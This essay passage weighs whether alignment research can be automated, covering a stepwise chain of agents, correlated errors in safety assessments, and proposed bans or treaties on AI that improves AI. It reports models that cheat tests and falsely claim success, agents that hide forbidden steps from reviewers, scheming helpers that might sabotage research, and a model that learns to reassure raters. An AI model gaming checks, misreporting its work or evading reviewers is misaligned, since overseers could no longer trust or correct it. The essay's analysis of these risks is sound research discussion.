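Yudkowsky also doubts that people can train a trustworthy helper, because human raters make systematic mistakes and an AI that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn the mistakes too. Suppose a company asks for essays on what is wrong with its safety plan, and its judges always pick the most reassuring one. A model trained on their choices will learn to reassure the company, and more ratings from the same judges will make it do so more reliably.

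Yudkowsky's claim about plans doesn't hold for everything an AI produces. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge did it with Claude in November 2026, yet a small program can check the formal version of that proof. An alignment proposal is harder to check than a proof. People can read it and run some experiments, but whether it works depends on how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave.

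In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth puts more of the blame on the people asking for help. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that the request makes no sense. Wentworth adds that in practice, a client this ignorant might not even hire a real expert, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan.

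For example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow that question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan will work, so they can't fix the mistake by trial and error. This mistake is easier to make with a raw language model than with today's assistants, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

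Wentworth mainly advises people to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial understanding would help, because people who know more about the work they delegate ask better questions and catch more mistakes. If he is right, human research without AI help is valuable even to a company that plans to automate most alignment work.

A reviewer replies below Wentworth's essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer thinks cautious people could benefit somewhat from an AI's proposals if they moved one step at a time and spent a long time on each. A reckless company might instead ask its own AI for a plan and follow overconfident advice.

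### Small steps

The dilemma looks worst when an AI system is far more capable than the people checking it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a plan that tries to avoid this situation by moving gradually. The plan draws on proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and others.

People begin with an AI they can check themselves, called Agent 0. People and Agent 0 then study how to align a slightly more capable system, Agent 1. They produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is safe. In this plan, "safe" means not scheming. If the probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the research on Agent 2, and so on.

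Suppose Agent 0 can reliably do work that would take a top researcher three months, and each new agent can handle tasks twice as long. Agent 12 could then do work that would take a researcher about a thousand years. People might be unable to judge Agent 12 themselves. They would trust it because they had checked Agent 0 and each agent had helped to check the next, which was only one step ahead of it.

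The chain avoids the circularity only if people can check Agent 0 without already having an AI they trust. Agent 0 must also be capable enough to help with Agent 1, because the chain cannot start if every AI that people can check is too weak to help.

At each step, the new agent must have good intentions, be able to do sound alignment research on a system more capable than itself, and look for mistakes as carefully as its predecessor did. Bowkis and colleagues note that the safety assessment therefore has to cover the agent's future research as well as its aims. Assessors must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

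Wentworth makes a similar point in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects early AIs that do research to produce a lot of "slop", work that looks fine at first but doesn't solve the problem. An early AI must help build a successor that solves the harder problems of the next stage, so its slop may make the process fail even if it isn't trying to harm anyone.

A mistake early in the chain can spread without any agent being dishonest. Suppose Agent 1 wrongly concludes that a certain pattern inside a model shows that the model is honest. It chooses a training method that produces this pattern in Agent 2, so Agent 2 passes a test for it. Agent 2 has learned from Agent 1's research, so it uses the same test on Agent 3. Every later agent passes, and each result seems to confirm the earlier ones.

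If each of the 12 steps from Agent 0 to Agent 12 has a 95% chance of preserving everything it should, the whole chain has a 54% chance. At 99% per step, the chain's chance rises to 89%.

These figures assume that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake. But agents that expected some errors could look for them, as scientists do with earlier work, and a varied group of agents would be more likely to notice when one of them made a mistake. This should work well for errors that a new experiment can expose, but it is less likely to work when the agents share a false belief about what the experiments show.

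### Mistakes without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that convinces everyone but is wrong. A scheming helper could deliberately sabotage the research, but they argue that the plan could fail even without sabotage. They set aside the possibility that people and agents find no solution, because everyone would then know that they had failed.

They start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down exactly how. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically wrong, so more people or more ratings won't correct it.

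Alignment research involves several tasks like this. Nobody can safely measure whether a very capable AI would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure substitutes, such as how it answers questions designed to test its honesty. Someone must then judge how well the results predict its behaviour in more dangerous situations, and combine many uncertain results into a single safety assessment.

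Even routine work involves many such judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret what the model does. At first, people would make most of the important judgements. Later, agents might invent the measures of success and write the safety assessments, while people acted more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that relied on it.

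Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer would probably understand this problem at once if someone pointed it out, so a second checker might be enough in this case.

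Reviewers could be unable to recognise other errors. A method for aligning superintelligence might rest on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI noticed across a vast amount of data and can't put into words. Agents can also produce far more research than people can, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

Models already make convincing mistakes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can usually catch this behaviour now, because they can run a program to check whether the code works. Bowkis and colleagues worry about similar behaviour on questions whose answers can't be checked by a program.

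### Human researchers make these mistakes too

People working without AI would still face this problem, because they would have to decide what indirect tests show and combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers have often judged badly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

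Physicists recovered from mistakes because they could test their ideas and try again. This has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to confirm. Mistakes in alignment may be even harder to correct, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

A reader of *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* commented that if people would fail to check human safety research even with plenty of time, they would also fail to solve the problem during a long pause in AI development. The circularity objection is therefore a reason to distrust AI help, but it doesn't show that people could succeed without that help.

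Carlsmith notes that researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research rather than just trying to please them. They may not have such evidence about an AI, in which case they have to examine its work more closely to be as confident in it.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so the case is weaker than it looks. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

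Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that none of them can detect the danger if it is false. The chance that all ten miss the danger is then about 5%, even if each study alone still misses it 20% of the time.

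| Evidence | Chance that every study misses the danger |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | About 1 in 10 million |
| Ten studies with the shared assumption | About 1 in 20 |
| A hundred studies with the shared assumption | About 1 in 20 |
| Ten studies with the shared assumption, plus one independent study | About 1 in 100 |

Ninety more studies of the same kind barely reduce the chance of missing the danger, while a single independent study divides that chance by five. Agents doing automated research can easily produce ninety similar studies, but they may find it much harder to produce an independent one, since copies of a model share the same training. Anthropic's agents, for instance, soon settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points.

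The mistake carries over into the safety assessment. Suppose people initially put the chance that the next agent was scheming at 10%, and the studies never raise false alarms. Ten clean results would reduce that chance to about one in 90 million if the studies were independent, but only to about one in 180 if they shared the doubtful assumption. In the second case, a company that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about half a million.

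Researchers can account for the ways they know pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record these connections and can be used to adjust the overall probability. But researchers may not know that two studies share a weakness, and the connections can change. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

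An assessment could instead rest on a few key studies that people had time to examine closely. But if an agent picked the studies, people would be relying on its judgement about which ones mattered. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and testing whether a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but a faithful condensed version would repeat any false assumption in the original.

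### Claims that are unsafe to test

The person from the thirteenth century could check the air conditioner by building it and feeling the air, but people can't safely check an alignment method by building a superintelligence and seeing what it does. Charlie Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team.

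Griffin describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe tests. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but cells may respond differently from people.

Developers can test research that makes AI more capable fairly safely and directly. If a company tries a new training method and the model does worse on a benchmark, the company loses some money and tries again. Even work that is hard to judge may eventually have measurable effects. For example, a company may not be able to tell whether a document about its culture is good, but it can look at its profits later. Griffin claims only that developers can usually find out, without causing a disaster, whether they have made AI more capable, not that more capable AI is safe.

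Alignment research has no obvious equivalent, because the direct test could be catastrophic and the safe tests may not measure the right thing. Yudkowsky also argues, in an essay for MIRI, that training can correct an AI's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with the wrong aims may do well in every case it meets during training. He says human science could overcome the difficulties he lists with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but his main objection is that people won't get the retries.

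Carlsmith is more hopeful, because other sciences also need ways to judge research that has no simple score. Companies that want AI to cure cancer must solve much the same problem, and their solutions might carry over to alignment. A reader of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objects in a comment that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and that developers can recover from failures, whereas alignment may depend on human judgement to the end. Carlsmith accepts that solutions from other sciences might come too late.

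Griffin's argument also applies to human research, since people without AI help can't safely run the direct test either. But if AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, automation could leave people with less time for the part of alignment they can't safely test. Griffin thinks much depends on whether alignment researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

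### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith proposes starting with the empirical research that experiments can check, and using it to find better ways for people to judge conceptual research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate and other ways of helping people judge AI. They could develop better tools for examining a model's internals, and study when good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

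This reply answers much of the circularity objection, because people would trust the early results based on experiments rather than an AI's word. But it assumes that people can build an alignment MVP mostly through empirical work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but he concedes that if building the MVP required a lot of conceptual help from AI, that help would have to come from something other than an MVP, or the plan would be circular.

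Someone would also have to decide whether the evidence as a whole showed that the MVP was safe. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly a conceptual task, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are likely to get it wrong. People have a better chance with the first assessment than with later ones, because the system would be near human level and there would be less evidence to combine.

Trust can also be partial. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) discusses relying fully on AI for some tasks while keeping others under control. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which handing over every decision requires complete trust, but handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational with less trust. For instance, a laboratory might let agents write and run experiments but leave people to decide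 what the results mean. This limits the damage from a bad judgement, but it leaves people with the most difficult judgements, where they may most need help.

### Training better judgement

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents to do well on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and they see two possible ways to do it. One is to train an agent on a similar task that people can score. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only become good at predicting the results of bad tests. To find out, people would have to judge the new tests, which they couldn't do in the first place.

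The other way is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. Some of the parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Splitting the judgement is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but people also have to combine the answers, and existing methods don't deal well with answers whose errors are correlated.

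Researchers can test possible solutions on finished research that a model hasn't seen. They could give the model the notes and code from halfway through a project, let it continue, and compare its conclusions with what the human researchers eventually found. That would show whether the model's judgement was good on problems people had solved, but not whether it would be good on problems people can't solve.

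Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, had already raised some of these worries in the comments on Leike's January 2026 essay. One was that a field relying on copies of one model would have no independent groups to catch shared mistakes. Leike agreed this was a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time while AI did more and more of the research, and thought they could prompt the models in ways that avoided shared errors. That should work for errors people eventually notice, but not for those that both the models and their reviewers miss.

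Pfau also doubted that people could pick out the fuzzy judgements and check them separately, because these judgements are made throughout a project. An agent writing code decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much. But he said that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that researchers hadn't made much progress on it.

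Pfau's last worry was that models would have fewer human examples to learn from as they moved beyond human ability. Leike answered that a human-level automated researcher wouldn't need to go far beyond human ability, so developers could collect examples from alignment researchers. He left it to the automated researcher to work out how to go much further. Pfau replied that a model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week may come to judge which ideas are promising in ways people can't understand. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of the research without knowing why or give up much of the speed they wanted from it.

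## What does the answer mean for a ban on AI that improves AI?

A government that doubts people can check AI's alignment research could ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, or ban superintelligence, until people know how to build it safely. But if people need AI's help to learn that, the ban may prevent the research needed to lift it. How serious this is depends on the sense in which AI help is required and on what the ban exempts.

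### When a ban could end

If aligning superhuman AI requires AI help in principle, a ban on all such help is permanent unless enhanced humans can solve the problems that today's researchers can't. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might still support the ban, but couldn't honestly call it temporary.

If AI help is required in practice, the effect of a ban depends mainly on which models it exempts. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence would take people 5,000 years alone, 200 years with today's models and ten years with slightly better ones. A ban that allows only today's models would shorten the wait by 4,800 years, but the wait would still outlast everyone alive now. In the step-by-step plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, such a ban would allow Agent 0 and forbid Agent 1. A ban that also allows the slightly better models could end within a decade, but it would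 let companies build the kind of system that worries the ban's supporters.

If researchers need AI help only because of a deadline, a ban that removes the deadline also removes the need for help. Researchers who would need 40 years without AI could take that long, provided the ban lasted and covered everyone. A pause by the United States alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team.

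Even a worldwide ban could weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If that continued under a ban, a model that now takes 10^24 arithmetic operations to train would take 10^22 in just over four years, making it much easier to train in secret. A ban that doesn't stop this progress therefore only postpones the deadline for aligning superhuman AI.

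People may also need stronger models to experiment on, even if they don't need the models' help. A ban on building such models could then block the research no matter how long the ban lasted.

### Which kinds of help to exempt

A literal ban on AI that improves AI would cover RLHF, because the reward model is an AI system. It would also cover the AI evaluators that OpenAI uses in training. Unless the drafters meant to stop nearly all training of language models, they would have to specify which uses of AI to ban.

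The smallest useful exemption would let people consult a fixed, existing model, so nobody would have to train a new one. The model could look for flaws in a safety plan, and people would decide what to do about them. People could also spend years testing the same model, whereas companies now replace their models within months. Long testing would expose many ordinary mistakes, although a model with a hidden objective might still pass.

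Agents that research training methods need a much larger exemption. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is plainly a case of one AI system improving another. The resulting methods may also have more than one use. For example, a way to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels could make the model more honest or better at designing AI chips. An inspector would have to judge what hundreds of training experiments were for, and some of Anthropic's agents have already tried to hide forbidden steps from a reviewer.

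Some help with research needs only the smaller exemption. A fixed model could label patterns inside another model, or search for proofs about learning agents and have Lean check the proofs. The exemption could therefore cover a good deal of alignment research without allowing agents to train new systems.

A model whose weights are fixed can still be dangerous, because someone could ask it how to train a more capable model and then follow its advice. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

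### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which it announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the project. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

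The statement doesn't mention AI-assisted safety research. It prohibits developing superintelligence rather than using AI in research, so AI systems used as critics and many research agents would seem to remain legal. The difficult case is an automated researcher that helps build its own successors, because a regulator could reasonably call that developing superintelligence.

AI's help in judging safety evidence could matter most at the end of the prohibition, when scientists would have to agree on whether that evidence was good enough. If they needed AI to understand it, their consensus would be only as reliable as the AI. Ending the prohibition would also require public support, which the public could withhold even if the scientists were right.

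### A treaty with limits on training

The MIRI team's draft treaty is far more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone could use to train an AI. The right-hand column below shows roughly how long training would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
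|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved techniques only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden without a special exemption | More than two years |

The upper limit is slightly below what it took to train a model near the frontier in August 2025. Companies could keep running the models they already had, under monitoring, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

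These rules allow a good deal of AI help. People could keep using existing models as critics, and agents could run small experiments. In Anthropic's August study, for instance, all the training for a typical failure took about 75 hours. If the agents used no more than 16 H100s, the whole search would fall below the lowest threshold.

The treaty could delay or prevent larger experiments. A new alignment method would not be on the list of approved techniques, so nobody could test it above 10^22 operations until officials added it. The treaty also restricts research into training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI. Officials would have to decide whether this rule covered a method that made a model both safer and more capable.

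The coalition's technical body could exempt particular activities, even above the upper limit. The draft treaty lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, but not automated alignment research. The body's director-general could exempt other activities, subject to a veto by the United States or China. So the treaty would let researchers use existing models to help with alignment, but building a better model for that work might require an exemption that neither government vetoes.

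The treaty has no end date, though its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions could include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Other conditions they suggest are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build AI cautiously.

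The consensus would be hard to reach because nobody could safely test the methods on a superintelligence beforehand. Even if scientists agreed, amending the treaty would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could keep the restrictions in place after the research had succeeded.

### A plan for twenty years

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes a similar view of the danger. It seeks a response to the risk of extinction that would work for at least 20 years and that countries would coordinate rather than have imposed on them. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti, who leads ControlAI, discussed the dangers of self-improving AI and what a mature science of intelligence would look like.

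A plan that opposes self-improving AI is harder to reconcile with agents that research training methods than with a fixed critic. Whether people could develop a mature science in 20 years without such agents depends partly on how much of the work must be done in sequence. If the sequential work took 50 years, as in the earlier example, hiring more people wouldn't be enough, but AI that reasoned faster might be.

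### Limits that rise

OpenAI has proposed limits that would loosen over time. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

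OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's main goals. OpenAI also wanted to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Under rising limits, unlike under a ban on AI that improves AI, an AI just below one threshold could help develop the safeguards needed to pass it. This largely avoids the problem of a ban that blocks the work needed to lift it.

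The danger is that developers may pass a threshold too soon. If an AI system helps produce the evidence that its successor is safe, a mistake in its research could loosen the limit. The proposal has few defences against this so far. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

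Solving alignment might not be enough to remove OpenAI's limits altogether. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". OpenAI expects the limits to rise partly as people become more capable. If people can't understand such a system even with help, solving alignment won't meet that condition.

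Anthropic announced a much smaller restriction on the same day. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This directly restricts AI that improves AI. Because the wait has a fixed length, it can always end, but its end doesn't show that anyone has learned enough to use the model safely.

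### More time or less help?

Supporters of a long halt think people need time more than they need AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare for it and solve the problems it poses. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a slowdown plan with Kokotajlo and others, suggested spreading development over many years, perhaps a decade.

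Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prepare for longer. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments would need years anyway to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. They accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early automated researchers might be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build.

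Those who want AI's help reply that extra time is useful only if people can use it to make progress. If Pachocki is right that a good theory of how AI generalises is unlikely to come soon without more powerful AI, a halt that froze AI at its present level would delay that theory. But a halt might last for decades, which could be long enough for people to develop the theory themselves.

Research during a halt could also weaken the halt. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* notes that researchers who studied existing language models until they understood them better might find more efficient methods. Another page, *Why a research ban?*, describes more efficient algorithms as a lethal danger because they could make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware. Human researchers could discover such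 algorithms too, so forbidding AI help wouldn't remove this risk.

A halt that began now could still let researchers use AI. Existing models can criticise research, write proofs and run experiments, and the MIRI treaty would let people keep using them. To show that such a halt would stall alignment research, critics would have to establish that help from these models isn't enough. Nobody knows whether it is, because the models have done well mainly on problems where answers can be scored reliably.

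Supporters of a halt would have to show that it was safe to leave those models running. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being used. That is harder to say now that METR estimates AI itself accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Scher and colleagues also warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. Inspectors might then have to keep the closest watch on the agents that could help most with alignment research.
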